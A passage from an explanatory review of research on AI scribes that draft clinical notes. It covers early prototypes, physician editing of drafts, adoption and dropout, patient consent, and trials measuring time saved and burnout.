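All five GPs reportedly began as post-call comparers. By their last consultation, according to Knoll and colleagues, 40% were augmenters, 35% comparers and 25% observers. These percentages cannot be a count of the five GPs, because each GP is 20% of the group and neither 35% nor 25% is a multiple of 20%.

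The figures are close to what a count of all 15 consultations would give, since six, five and four out of 15 are 40%, 33% and 27%. But that would mean all the comparers came from the five GPs' first consultations and nobody worked that way by the end, which contradicts the description. The researchers don't explain the calculation, but they may instead have estimated how much of the last consultation each GP spent in each style.

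The categories are also imprecise. Comparers are defined as ignoring the panel while the patient is talking, but the same GPs kept glancing at it in the same first consultations. The safest conclusion is that the GPs changed how they worked within an hour and a half and did not all end up with the same method. That is useful for designers to know, but the percentages don't predict how many clinicians will work in each way.

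The study also doesn't show how GPs would cope with a bad draft. A doctor who knew the script in advance wrote the panel's text, so it was unlikely to contain errors such as reporting chest pain that the patient had denied. When the researchers asked, all five GPs said the panel was valuable, but they were largely praising that doctor's work.

### Machine, hybrid and human notes in Toronto

Li, Crampton and colleagues (2021) tested drafts of different quality in *Automating Clinical Documentation with Digital Scribes*. They recruited 20 practising primary care physicians and four family medicine residents from the Toronto area. Each saw up to four patients, played by professional actors, in an examination room at a teaching hospital while the researchers watched through a one-way mirror. Three of the patients had a single main complaint (a cough, abdominal pain or chest pain), and the fourth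 had insomnia and absent periods, which might or might not be related.

Half of the physicians took notes as they normally would. The researchers asked the other half to take none and just talk to the patient. After the last consultation, every physician reviewed the notes the "system" produced, edited them to their own standard while thinking aloud, and scored each one from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 10 (as good as their own notes). The physicians didn't know that the notes came from three different sources.

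For a machine note, a commercial speech recognition service transcribed the conversation, the researchers corrected the transcript, and a program called Autoscribe picked out symptoms, drugs, diagnoses and similar items and sorted them into the SOAP sections. For a hybrid note, a second-year medical resident edited a machine note by moving text to the right section, deleting irrelevant lines, correcting mistakes and adding details such as duration to facts the machine had already found. For a human note, the same resident listened to the consultation and wrote the whole note.

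The physicians reviewed 91 notes. All the figures below are medians, and the edits to individual sections therefore don't add up to the totals.

| | Machine | Hybrid | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score out of 10 | 2 | 3 | 8 |
| Lines left unchanged | 8% | 31% | 74% |
| Edits to the whole note | 48 | 17 | 6 |
| Edits to subjective section | 16 | 13 | 2 |
| Edits to objective section | 7 | 4.5 | 4 |
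| Edits to assessment | 8 | 3 | 1 |
| Edits to plan | 12 | 4 | 1 |

The machine-written notes annoyed people because they listed symptoms the patient had denied and marked reported symptoms as absent. One note listed "patient has fever" under the plan, and another repeated that the patient had a burn or was burning. Several physicians said they could not trust software that got important findings wrong, and one would have preferred to write the note from scratch because that "would have been faster than editing".

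The resident's tidying of the hybrid notes cut the number of edits by almost two-thirds, yet the median score rose by only one point. The physicians agreed these notes were easier to read and matched what they remembered, but much was still missing, including when a symptom began, what set it off and how severe it was. The assessment and plan sounded like what the doctor had told the patient and lacked the reasoning a colleague would look for. One physician called this reasoning "second order thinking" and pointed out that it differs from what doctors say to patients. Another said much of the plan "happens in your head" and that doctors tend to write it down after the patient has left.

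A draft without errors could still be unacceptable if it left things out, because a physician can delete a wrong line quickly but has to remember or work out a missing one. Li and colleagues grouped the physicians' comments under accuracy, completeness, relevance and comprehensibility, and the physicians cared least about comprehensibility. They commented on style mainly when a note was otherwise good. Seven became more critical of the writing when they reached the notes written by humans, and one, who admitted to "being neurotic", wanted sentences to begin with capital letters.

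Physicians made three or four insertions in the objective section, whether the note was machine, hybrid or human, because they had examined the patient without describing the findings aloud. Most didn't mind, since they were used to typing in examination results and expected to keep doing so.

#### How far the scores can be trusted

Every physician received the hybrid notes first, then the machine notes, then the human notes. Li and colleagues chose this order because the hybrid notes took longest to prepare and the human notes were ready soonest. The study therefore can't fully separate the effect of the kind of note from the effect of the order. By the time they reached the human notes, the physicians had spent most of two hours in the session and may have been too tired to make many changes. A competent note may also have looked better because it came after a very bad one.

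But the order of review can't explain the whole pattern. If the physicians had only grown more lenient, the machine notes in the middle would have scored higher than the hybrid notes that came first, but they scored lower. The gap between machine and human notes is also probably too large for fatigue alone to explain. The comparison between hybrid and human notes is less certain because they came at opposite ends of the review, and the true difference may be smaller than five points.

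The corrected transcripts made Autoscribe look better than it would in a clinic, where nobody corrects the speech recognition output before the next program uses it. It still scored 2 out of 10, so most of its problems came from selecting and organizing the information rather than from transcription errors.

The machine score is now mainly of historical interest because Autoscribe predates the large language models in today's AI scribes. Li and colleagues included the human notes to represent what future software might achieve, and the results for those notes are probably a better guide to current products. Even notes that physicians rated 8 out of 10 needed about six edits each, many of them to add findings that nobody had said aloud. But a resident who listens carefully is unlikely to make up an examination, so the human notes give little indication of how physicians would deal with a fluent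 draft that contains fabrications.

#### Consulting without taking notes

Physicians who took no notes scored the drafts in the same pattern as those who did, but the actors playing patients found them more "present" than the note-takers, some of whom had typed in silence. This is useful evidence for the benefit that Babylon's GPs hoped for, because it comes from the patient's side of the consultation. Of the 24 physicians, 21 were optimistic that such software could help them engage with patients and finish their notes faster.

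The same physicians seemed less at ease. They paused more and repeated questions, and said afterwards that they had found it harder to keep everything in mind. One explained that typing normally gives a few seconds to think about what to say or do next. Without it, the physician said "um" more often. This suggests that note-taking may help clinicians think partly by creating a socially acceptable pause. But the researchers had imposed the new way of working that day, and the discomfort might fade with practice.

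The physicians also had to start and stop the recording themselves. They did both on time in only 69% of consultations, and otherwise pressed the button late or forgot to press it. A recording that starts several minutes late may miss the patient's explanation of why they came. Even so, none of the physicians wanted the software to listen all the time. They wanted an easy way to switch it off, for example, one said, when a patient talks about drug use, domestic violence or an affair.

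### Should the note appear during the consultation?

Nearly all of Babylon's GPs wanted the note to appear quickly. The five who saw the mock-ups worried about having to wait for it. In the Wizard-of-Oz round, two of the five complained that the text arrived too slowly, and all five, when asked, said that something close to real time would be highly desirable. They wanted to confirm that the software had captured a point before the conversation moved on.

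The Toronto physicians disagreed about whether they would want a live display during consultations. They had to imagine one, because they saw no generated text until all their consultations were over. One said a visual cue would help, because family doctors see such a variety of problems that it is easy to forget things. Another would rather not have the display, expecting to be tempted to read whatever appeared to make sure it was right. Li and colleagues concluded that designers need to work out how much feedback reassures doctors without distracting them.

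Babylon's experience gives some support to both physicians, since its GPs used the growing note as a check but were also distracted by it at first. The disagreement may come partly from the setting. On a video call, the note and the patient's face share a screen, so a glance between them is barely noticeable. In an examination room, the doctor has to turn visibly towards a monitor.

How much a live note distracts a doctor also depends on how they use it. Looking up once or twice to confirm that the main points are there takes little attention, but reading every new line replaces typing with proofreading. The mock consultations suggest that GPs can move away from constant checking, but a reliable clinician was operating the panel. With software that makes more mistakes, constant checking might be sensible.

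The case for a live note therefore rests mainly on ten Babylon GPs and the plausible argument that clinicians can ask the patient about a gap only during the consultation. None of these studies compared consultations with and without a live note to see whether doctors asked more of the questions they needed to. Researchers could run this comparison fairly easily with actors playing patients, since they would know which facts each actor was ready to reveal.

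### What people say they will do

Clinicians can reliably tell researchers when a screen distracts them and which lines of a note they would never sign. The edits in Toronto are stronger evidence because the physicians were doing the work in front of the researchers, not just predicting how they would do it. A prototype can also reveal a serious fault with very few users. If all five GPs in a test can't bear to look at a transcript, a company has good reason to try something else before spending money on it.

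The praise should be treated with more caution. The Babylon GPs were again talking to their own employer, and some of the favourable answers came only in reply to a direct question. Simulations also remove much of what makes clinical work difficult. The Toronto physicians had 15 to 25 minutes for each patient and reviewed their notes at the end, with researchers listening and no other patients waiting. They probably read more carefully than they would at the end of a full clinic.

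A later UK survey by Derksen and colleagues shows that intending to use an AI scribe does not always lead to regular use. Only 14% of GPs who had never used one ruled out doing so in future. Among those who had tried one and stopped, 65% intended to use one again and 6% did not. Current users reported using their scribes in 60% of consultations on average, with answers ranging from 5% to 100%.

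## How do clinicians work with generated drafts in real consultations?

Babylon next gave working software to five of its GPs, who used it in 307 unscripted consultations with real patients over three weeks. The GPs no longer had a hidden clinician supplying reliable sentences.

### Babylon's live test

Before the test, Knoll and colleagues rebuilt the software around what the earlier GPs had asked for. The original version needed a complete transcript before it could write anything, so they retrained it on transcripts cut into pieces so that it could add to the note during the call. The new version never rewrote its earlier sentences, which meant GPs didn't have to recheck text they had already checked.

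Each GP had an hour of training, which included a warning that the software could not capture anything unspoken and that the GP was still legally responsible for the note. The researchers also told the GPs to keep recording the key information themselves, in case the drafts were wrong. They interviewed the GPs before and after the test, watched four hours of each GP's consultations, surveyed them after consultations and logged when they copied generated text.

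In the first sessions the researchers observed, all five GPs took their own notes and ignored the draft. By the end they were all copying from it, though in very different amounts:

| GP | Share of draft copied | Overlap of final note with draft | Consultations |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 97% | 50% | 101 |
| B | 23% | 13% | 81 |
| C | 42% | 22% | 69 |
| D | 50% | 34% | 18 |
| E | 13% | 19% | 38 |

The overlap column uses the wording shared by the draft and the final note to estimate how much of the note came from the software. GP A copied almost all of the draft but still supplied about half of the final wording, presumably largely because the software never drafted a diagnosis or plan. The measure also counts coincidental matches, such as when a GP types "no fever" and the draft contains the same words.

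The five GPs' copied shares average 45%. But GP A held 101 of the consultations and GP D only 18, and weighting each GP by number of consultations raises the average to about 52%. Without GP A, it drops to about 30%. GP A copied nearly all of the draft, while B and E copied less than a quarter, so a design that assumes clinicians typically copy half would be wrong for all three. The instruction to keep taking notes probably also reduced copying, since GPs who had already typed the main points had less reason to copy them.

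The GPs always edited the generated text before using it. They corrected errors, split the text into paragraphs and changed pronouns to suit their own style. They also replaced expressions such as "on Saturday" with a date, because a colleague reading the note months later would not know which Saturday it was.

All five clinicians went back to writing their own notes in difficult consultations, such as calls about several interconnected problems, calls about mental health, and calls with patients who explained everything at length. Clinicians in Babylon's first interviews had predicted trouble with multiple problems. The return to manual notes is a problem for the software because these may well be the calls in which a GP would most like to stop typing and listen.

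Before and after the test, the GPs rated three tasks from 1 (very difficult) to 10 (very easy). Their average ratings were:

| Task | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Focusing on the patient | 6.2 | 8.3 |
| Multitasking during the consultation | 5.8 | 6.8 |
| Writing the note within the ten minutes | 4.8 | 5.5 |

Attention improved most, as the GPs who saw the mock-ups had expected. But there were only five GPs in the trial. Their ratings for finishing on time rose by 3.5 points in total, and one GP moving from 4 to 7 would account for most of that. The five had also agreed in advance to use the software and were rating their employer's product. All of them said they wanted to keep using it.

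### What changed with large language models

Babylon's software drafted only part of a note, but scribes built on large language models can draft all of it, including the assessment and plan. *Physicians’ Lived Experiences with AI Scribes* (Huang, Jelich and colleagues, 2025) studied 17 primary care physicians in the Toronto area who had used one of these scribes. Two researchers shadowed five of the physicians for up to four hours each and then interviewed them. The other 12 demonstrated their usual routine online and answered questions about it. The physicians used a range of products.

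The main benefit, which Babylon's GPs had also reported, was undivided attention during the visit. For one physician, the best thing about the scribe was "not to have to split my focus." Many of the physicians left it off in routine visits because they saw no need for it. One had templates for predictable visits and could finish those notes with a few clicks, which was quicker than reading and correcting a draft. Babylon's GPs, by contrast, had stopped using their software when a consultation became complicated. If both patterns hold for current products, scribes are most useful for moderately complex visits.

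The physicians also liked having a full record in case of a legal dispute, but a note containing everything was harder to follow when they had to read it before the next visit. One said such a note "doesn't make sense from a clinical perspective". The English GP who needed five minutes to catch up on an AI-generated note had the same complaint.

Some physicians distrusted the scribe when its drafts went beyond the conversation. One had hoped for help taking histories and lost confidence when the software began suggesting next steps. The same physician found "referred the patient to a specialist" in a note, which misrepresented how the consultation had ended. Another physician's scribe cited medical literature to support a recommendation, and the physician worried that this gave "false reassurance" about a decision already made. Babylon avoided this problem by keeping diagnoses and advice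 out of its drafts.

The physicians were much happier for software to fetch information or fill in forms. They wanted it to prepare laboratory requests and referral letters, or to find the old note when a patient mentions a knee problem from two years ago. Huang and colleagues describe these results as preliminary and don't report how many physicians held each view. *Physician Perspectives on Ambient AI Scribes*, another interview study, found a similar division. Physicians were mostly positive about the scribes' effect on their mental workload and attention to patients, but mostly negative about the accuracy, style and length of the notes.

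### What clinicians change in the drafts

Comparing a generated draft with the signed note shows what clinicians changed, whereas interviews depend on what they remember and choose to mention. The University of California, Irvine's health system kept both versions, and its researchers have analysed them in several ways.

In *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation*, Cho, Guo and colleagues (2026) compared the draft and finalized versions of 71,173 note sections from 34,726 consultations. They used a dictionary that matches everyday terms to medical ones, such as "high blood pressure" to "hypertension". Everyday terms fell by 28.1% from draft to final version, and medical terms fell by 29.1%. This suggests that clinicians were not mainly translating the patient's language, which would have increased the number of medical terms. Only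 1.2% of the everyday terms that clinicians removed were directly replaced with their medical equivalents.

Clinicians were therefore mostly making the notes shorter. The dictionary will have missed some replacements, but probably not enough to change this conclusion. The Babylon GPs who saw the mock-ups had worried that software would write in patients' everyday words, but in Irvine that was a much smaller problem than length.

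For Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, eight coders examined 200 edited notes by 73 clinicians in 33 specialties. The drafts came from two commercial products. The coders divided the edits into 713 passages and recorded what had changed in each:

| What the edit changed | Share of edited passages |
|---|---|
| Tests, procedures and orders | 40% |
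| Symptoms | 30% |
| Medication | 27% |
| Diagnosis | 26% |
| Past medical history | 19% |
| Social circumstances | 18% |
| Everyday or medical wording | 7% |
| Degree of certainty | 4% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because one passage could contain several kinds of change. Many edits were small but important. One clinician changed "Keppra one pump BID" to "Keppra 500 mg BID", a usable dose of an epilepsy drug, taken twice a day. Another changed a hospital admission to an emergency department visit. Specialists often added detail that a general draft lacked. One hand surgeon replaced a general description of the symptoms with findings for each finger.

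The table doesn't show how often clinicians edit, because the researchers sampled only notes with edits. They also had no recordings, so they couldn't check whether the draft or the clinician's correction was right.

In early 2026, the same team interviewed 15 primary care clinicians and 15 specialists to find out why clinicians make these changes (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026, *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*). Nearly all of them had used the scribe in more than 50 consultations, so people who had tried it briefly and given up were largely missing.

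Some of the errors came from other people in the room. One draft attributed a spouse's transplant to the patient. In another case, a nurse came in to discuss a different patient's chemotherapy orders, and the draft included the discussion. Clinicians also added pertinent negatives that they had asked about but the draft had left out.

Some clinicians had to make the draft less certain. One described saying "possibly this" and finding it stated as definite. Another had to say that tests were meant to confirm a diagnosis, or the draft would present the diagnosis as already confirmed. A specialist had learned to write "low suspicion for lupus" instead of "it's not lupus", partly as legal protection in case lupus turned up later. Edits to certainty are rare, at 4% of passages, but *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (2026) found that where clinicians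 replaced text, they added hedging more often than they removed it.

Clinicians made other changes for insurers. A neurosurgeon had to make sure the note recorded how many weeks of physical therapy a patient had tried, because the insurance company would not otherwise approve an operation. An oncology clinician had to document the consent discussion in far more detail than anyone would naturally use with a patient. A draft can therefore be a fair account of the conversation but lack details needed for billing.

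#### Information the software never had

Some edits add facts that the software could not have known. In *Actionable Feedback*, Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how common this is, using 30,000 notes from Abridge, a large AI scribe company with which they were all affiliated. They looked only at the assessment and plan. A language model flagged 57% of the notes as containing at least one change that the software's input did not support. One of the researchers checked 20 notes by hand and judged 80% of them to be true cases. Applying that proportion to the 57% gives about 46%.

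Only twenty notes were checked, so the true share could be anywhere from about a third to a little over half, allowing for chance alone. Even at the lower figure, clinicians would still have to add to many of their notes if the scribe never misheard or misunderstood anything. The seven clinicians Babylon first interviewed had said this, as had the Toronto physicians who typed in their examination findings regardless of who wrote the draft. Giving the software access to the patient's record would supply some of the missing facts, such as recent test results, but not a conversation in the corridor or an impression the clinician kept private.

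This also makes it harder for software to learn from corrections. Jeong and colleagues trained models on simulated clinicians' edits to hospital discharge summaries. The models' summaries became more like those of clinicians, but also contained more statements that their source documents did not support, because some of the edits had added facts missing from those documents. Removing such edits from the training material largely prevented this.

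#### Heavy editors and people who change nothing

Clinicians in Irvine differed in their editing as much as Babylon's five GPs had. Cho and colleagues grouped 207 of them by how much the number of everyday terms changed between draft and final note. Most (175) were moderate editors. Another 28 removed about eight times as many everyday terms on average, which suggests they were rewriting whole drafts. The other four left the count unchanged in every section. They may have had unusually good drafts or may not have been reading them closely.

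*Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* reports a trial in hospital outpatient clinics where clinicians accepted 58% of the scribe's outputs without changing them, whereas Babylon's GPs had edited every draft they used. Better software probably explains part of the difference. But a draft signed without edits is good evidence of quality only if someone checked it, and research on how many errors clinicians miss gives reason to doubt that.

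Physicians can notice when a colleague has not checked a generated note. In *Implementation Evaluation of an AI Scribing Tool in the Ambulatory Setting*, Ketchersid, Jost and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 physicians at the University of California, Davis, where using Abridge's AI scribe was optional. One described a primary care doctor's note containing recommendations that would normally need a surgical specialist's judgement, apparently left in from the draft. Another had become cautious about any referral from a colleague who used AI. A third was more positive because the AI notes contained more information than the very short ones some colleagues usually wrote.

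### Changing the consultation to suit the software

Experienced users edit the draft afterwards, but they also change how they speak during the consultation so that there is less to correct, as many of the clinicians in Irvine had done. If a patient points to a rash, for example, the clinician says aloud that it is on the right arm. One clinician described each step of a rectal examination aloud, and another recited standard phrases such as "lungs are clear". Some summarised the visit at the end, problem by problem.

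Physicians at Davis used similar methods. One introduced each topic aloud ("now we're going to talk about…"), and the scribe then produced separate paragraphs instead of "one jumbled thing". A few dictated the patient's past medical history to the scribe before entering the room, because nobody was likely to mention it during the visit. Others wrote a preliminary note in advance and pasted the generated text underneath, or built templates for the sections the scribe handled badly.

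Some of these habits may help patients too. A clear summary at the end of a visit gives the patient a chance to correct it, and two Babylon GPs offered a similar chance by reading the generated text back. Stating examination findings aloud is less clearly helpful. Guo and colleagues warn that medical jargon spoken for the recording could confuse patients, especially those with limited English. Physicians at Davis widely agreed that the scribe was little help with the physical examination, since describing everything aloud would be cumbersome and could make the patient uncomfortable.

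All of this takes practice, and few of the physicians at Davis had learned it from the training, an 11-minute video they had to watch before they could use the scribe. Some could not remember what was in the video, and others did not remember watching it. According to Ketchersid and colleagues, it contained tips that would have solved or reduced many of the problems the physicians complained about. Because the scribe was easy to start using, physicians learned by trial and error and missed features that might have helped them.

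The physicians also disagreed about whether having software draft their notes was good for their thinking. Many found that editing a draft took less mental effort than composing a note. But one said that even now, "as I'm writing the note on someone, I have a new insight" that had not come up in the room. Two of Babylon's seven clinicians had valued writing for the same reason. The physicians were most concerned about medical students, who learn to reason partly by writing notes, and differed widely on when trainees should be allowed to start using a scribe.

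### Emergency departments, wards and nursing

Most of the clinicians in these studies saw patients by appointment, with one conversation producing one note. Emergency departments are less orderly, but doctors there have used scribes heavily. *Berta* (Vaid, Weldon and colleagues, 2026) describes a scribe that Alberta's public health service built with its own emergency physicians. Between November 2024 and July 2025, 198 physicians used it in 22,148 sessions at 105 sites, even though they had to copy each note into the health record by hand. Monthly use rose from 680 sessions to 5,530. The physicians could choose among several kinds of note, including one for handing patients over to colleagues, and 42% of users customised at least one template.

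These figures show that emergency physicians found the scribe worth using, but not how much of each draft they kept, because Vaid and colleagues counted sessions rather than edits.

On a hospital ward, a patient's story is spread over many short conversations, often with several staff present. Much of the research there still concerns expectations or simulations. In *Exploring the Potential of Ambient AI for Inpatient Documentation*, junior doctors took part in simulated ward rounds, sometimes leading and sometimes operating the scribe. *Clinician Perspectives on Ambient AI Scribes in the Intensive Care Unit* describes what clinicians hoped for in interviews. One senior doctor pointed out that nobody currently documents the handover from the operating theatre to intensive care. Another thought that doctors would have to state their assessment and plan more systematically during rounds, which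 would help trainees and nurses as well as the software. A nurse hoped that scribes would reduce copying and pasting in the doctors' notes.

*Time Savings Through an AI Speech Assistant for Nursing Documentation* describes the research on nurses as mixed and more limited than the research on physicians. Many studies of speech assistants for nurses reported benefits, but a substantial number found no significant effect, partly because the assistants fitted poorly into nurses' work and existing record systems.

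In a Singapore nursing project, *Nurse-Led Ambient AI Scribe for Patient Safety Incident Investigation Reports (Project NARRATE)*, nursing supervisors describe an incident aloud, with prompts for the important points, and the software arranges the account into a report. If a safety-critical point is missing, the draft contains a visible reminder for the supervisor to fill it in. The project is closer to dictation than to a scribe listening to a consultation, in that the supervisor speaks in order to produce a document and the software doesn't have to work out which parts of a conversation matter.

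### Who stops using a scribe

Many clinicians with access to software that drafts their notes never try it. *Enterprise-wide simultaneous deployment of ambient scribe technology* reports on an academic health system that introduced a scribe everywhere at once. By the end of the study, about half of the people with access had tried it, and they had used it for 20.1% of all visit notes. Some of the others lacked the Apple device it required, did not know it was available, or had no time to set it up. Some did not want AI involved in their notes or were content with how they already worked.

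Estimates of how many clinicians stop using a scribe vary widely. In the survey by Derksen and colleagues, 240 British GPs were using a scribe and 136 had used one in the past, so 36% of those who had tried one had stopped. *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload* followed 414 clinicians in a network of emergency departments for about a year and classified 202 as active users and 20 as dropouts, so 9% of those who had ever used the scribe had stopped. Most of the active users relied on it for more than 40% of their notes.

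The two figures measure different things. The survey could count a GP who tried a product for a few days as a past user, and most of those who had stopped intended to use a scribe again, so some may have been switching products. The British GPs named 34 scribes, but Heidi Health and Accurx Scribe were the most common among both current and past users, so there is little evidence in the survey that one bad product caused GPs to stop. The emergency figures also look less impressive when they include all 414 clinicians. About half were not using the scribe a year after its introduction, most of them apparently because they had never started.

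Clinicians who stop using a scribe often already have a fast way of writing notes. One physician at Davis normally copied the previous note, including the assessment and plan, and updated it. The scribe could not work from that note, so the physician "had to delete and redo" what it produced. Another gave the scribe back because it put information in the wrong places and "definitely slowed me down". At the health system that introduced a scribe everywhere, clinicians gave up because editing took longer than their usual method, the drafts were too wordy or contained errors, or the patient had too many complex problems. Some felt the scribe missed the nuances of a discussion about informed consent.

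Clinicians differ in how much they mind editing drafts. In *Clinician Experiences With Ambient Scribe Technology to Assist With Documentation Burden*, some found the need to review and correct drafts insignificant, while others gave it as their reason for not using the scribe. The difference may depend partly on how they would otherwise write their notes. An imperfect draft helps a doctor who would otherwise spend the evening typing notes from memory a lot, but it helps one who has a well-made template very little.

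Clinicians are also less patient when they can't fix a recurring problem. Some primary care staff in the English pilot stopped before the study ended, and Cresswell and colleagues attribute this largely to limited functions, inaccurate text and the difficulty of changing prompts and templates. The supplier had to test and validate each change, which caused delays. At Davis, several physicians who had not adopted the scribe resented being asked to test an unfinished product. One had heard that the software might learn from corrections, but "wasn't getting paid to train it". Several of them were willing to reconsider it in a few years.

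Clinicians who keep their scribe software may still use it for only part of the note. In Irvine, they could insert the history, examination, results, and assessment and plan separately. Guo and colleagues found that many either edited the drafts extensively or used only the sections they considered reliable. Having to do this was a bigger problem for specialists. A psychiatrist there called the drafted assessments "severely lacking" because so much of psychiatry depends on the difference between what patients say and what they may mean.

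Language also affects whether physicians use a scribe. *Physician Perspectives on Ambient AI Scribes* lists limited usefulness with patients who don't speak English as a barrier, but one physician at Davis assumed the scribe understood Pashto. A physician who doesn't speak the patient's language can't check the draft against what the patient said.

### How patients react, and how clinicians ask for consent

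Surveys suggest that patients who have experienced a scribe mostly accept it. In *Patient perspectives on clinicians’ use of ambient AI scribes*, most respondents found it helpful and wanted their clinician to use it again. But most were at least 70, the response rate is unknown, and the survey did not cover privacy, trust or the accuracy of the note. Patients who disliked the recording may have been less likely to respond, and those who refused it would have had no experience to report.

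Babylon treated the software as part of its normal service and asked patients for consent only when researchers were going to watch the call. The script told patients that observers were learning "how we use our internal systems" and did not mention that software would be drafting the note. Clinicians now commonly ask for consent before they switch on a scribe. *Informed Consent for Ambient Documentation Using Generative AI in Ambulatory Care* describes a New York pilot in which clinicians obtained spoken consent at the start of each visit.

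Clinicians often struggle to explain what patients are agreeing to. Physicians in *Impact of Ambient Scribes on Primary Care Communication Pathways* had difficulty answering questions about where the recording goes, who can see it and what would happen if someone stole the data. In some visits, they chose not to mention or use the scribe. Some physicians at Davis knew of no rule except that they had to ask permission. One believed the scribe should be off during psychiatric discussions but did not always pause it.

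A patient who agrees at the start may also change their mind during the visit. Some patients asked the physician to switch the scribe off, and others hesitated when the conversation turned to mental or sexual health. The Toronto physicians who tested Autoscribe foresaw this and asked for an easy way to stop the recording. *Impact of Ambient Scribes on Primary Care Communication Pathways* recommends a pause control and a recording indicator that patients can see, and suggests moving part of the explanation to an electronic form before the visit. A form would give patients more time to read about storage and access, but they would still need the pause control because they don't always know beforehand what they will tell their doctor.

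## Does the software save time or reduce strain?

Two randomised trials published in late 2025 compared AI scribes with clinicians' usual way of writing notes. In the larger one, *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025), Lukac, Turner and colleagues randomly assigned 238 outpatient physicians in 14 specialties to Microsoft's DAX Copilot, a rival product, Nabla, or no scribe. The trial ran for two months at the University of California, Los Angeles. The researchers measured how long physicians spent on each note and used questionnaires to ask about burnout (exhaustion and detachment from one's work) and how demanding the work felt.

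The table compares the change in each scribe group with the change in the group that had no scribe. The brackets give 95% confidence intervals, the ranges of true effects that fit the data reasonably well.

| Measure | DAX | Nabla |
|---|---|---|
| Time per note | −1.7% (−9.4 to +5.9) | −9.5% (−17.2 to −1.8) |
| Burnout, stress and working conditions (10 to 50, higher is better) | +2.83 (1.28 to 4.37) | +2.69 (1.14 to 4.23) |
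| Task load (0 to 400) | −39.9 (−71.9 to −7.9) | −31.7 (−63.8 to +0.4) |
| Work exhaustion (0 to 4) | −0.32 (−0.55 to −0.08) | −0.23 (−0.46 to +0.01) |

The time savings were small. According to UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time*, physicians with Nabla went from 4 minutes 30 seconds per note to 3 minutes 49 seconds, a drop of 41 seconds. But physicians without a scribe also became 18 seconds faster, so only about 23 seconds can be credited to Nabla. Over a clinic of 20 visits, that is just under eight minutes, with a confidence interval of about 2 to 15 minutes. For DAX, eMarketer's *AI scribes raise ROI questions after minimal time saved in study* gives a difference of 5 seconds per note, or less than two minutes per clinic, which could easily be due to chance.

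These figures are averages over all visits, but the physicians used DAX in only 33.5% of their visits and Nabla in 29.5%. If the whole saving came from visits with a scribe, Nabla saved about 78 seconds per visit, and a physician who used it for all 20 visits would save 26 minutes. That estimate is probably too high, because physicians likely used the scribe where they expected it to help most.

The evidence that Nabla saves more time than DAX is weak. An earlier version of the paper, *A Randomized-Clinical Trial of Two Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes*, compares the two products directly. Time per note fell by 7.8% more with Nabla, but the confidence interval runs from 0.1% to 15.5%, so the real difference could be close to zero.

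Physicians reported similar relief with either product, roughly 6% to 10% of each scale's range. DAX users reported at least as much relief as Nabla users, although DAX saved them almost no time. Either scribes make work easier in some way other than saving time, or the physicians' answers partly reflect what they expected.

### The Wisconsin and Duke trials

The other trial took place at the University of Wisconsin, where 66 practitioners used Abridge's scribe. It had a stepped-wedge design, meaning that everyone eventually received the scribe but started at randomly assigned times. *Ambient artificial intelligence effectively reduced work exhaustion among healthcare providers* (Xi, 2026) describes three groups that started six weeks apart over a 24-week trial. Clinicians still waiting for the scribe served as the comparison group.

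*Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine* summarises the results, which were more favourable than UCLA's. Documentation time fell by about 22 minutes a day, and a combined score for exhaustion and disengagement improved by 0.44 points. Professional fulfilment rose by 0.14 points, which was not statistically significant. The hospital and a federal research grant paid for the trial. Afshar and Baumann (2026) state in *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence* that the software company provided no funding.

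The savings of 22 minutes a day at Wisconsin and eight minutes per 20 visits at UCLA do not directly contradict each other, because the trials tested different products on different clinicians, and UCLA's physicians left the scribe off in most visits. The Wisconsin trial also had only 66 participants, so its result depends more on who happened to take part.

Chowdhury, Casey and colleagues (2026) at Duke University gave each of 160 volunteers two scribes in random order. HIStalk, a health technology news site, reports that clinicians were more satisfied with one product and spent less time on notes with it. Burnout scores and after-hours documentation did not differ meaningfully. Because the trial compared one scribe with another, it can't show whether either is better than none. But the results fit the UCLA finding that two products can differ in speed and have much the same effect on burnout.

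### Larger studies of clinicians who chose a scribe

The largest study, *Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity* (Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues, JAMA, April 2026), covers 8,581 clinicians at five US academic health systems, of whom 1,809 received a scribe between June 2023 and August 2025. At four of the five systems, clinicians chose whether to have one. The researchers compared the change in adopters' time in the health record with the change in everyone else's over the same months. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes any trend that affects both groups equally.

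The table gives the estimated savings in minutes per eight hours of scheduled appointments:

| Clinicians with a scribe | Documentation | All work in the record |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 16.0 | 13.4 |
| Primary care | 26.9 | 25.0 |
| Medical specialties | 12.5 | 9.9 |
| Surgical specialties | 7.0 | 2.8 (could be chance) |
| Used it in at least half of visits | 27.3 | 21.3 |
| Used it less, or use unknown | 9.8 | 9.1 |

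The JAMA study found an overall saving of 10% of documentation time, close to the 9.5% for Nabla in the UCLA trial. This agreement makes both figures more believable because the studies have different weaknesses. The UCLA trial was small, and the JAMA study wasn't randomized.

Frequent users saved nearly three times as much documentation time as the rest, but only 32% of adopters used the scribe in at least half of their visits. Using it more may well save more time. Frequent users may also have used it often because it suited their patients and their way of working, in which case others would save less time by using it more.

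The clinicians worked an estimated 3.1 minutes less outside scheduled hours, but this reduction was not clear, as the confidence interval ran from 6.8 minutes less to 0.5 minutes more. Each clinician saw about one extra patient every two weeks, worth an estimated $167 a month in billing, although none of the health systems required clinicians to book more patients to get a scribe. Rotenstein and colleagues suggest that clinicians also spent some of the saved time on messages, test results or reading the record, but they did not measure this.

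### What a missing control group does

A simple before-and-after comparison of the JAMA data would have overstated the benefit. After scribes arrived at their institutions, adopters' total time in the record fell by an average of 35 minutes per eight scheduled hours. But the other clinicians' time also fell, by about 10 minutes, and after the researchers adjusted for this and other differences, the estimated saving was 13.4 minutes.

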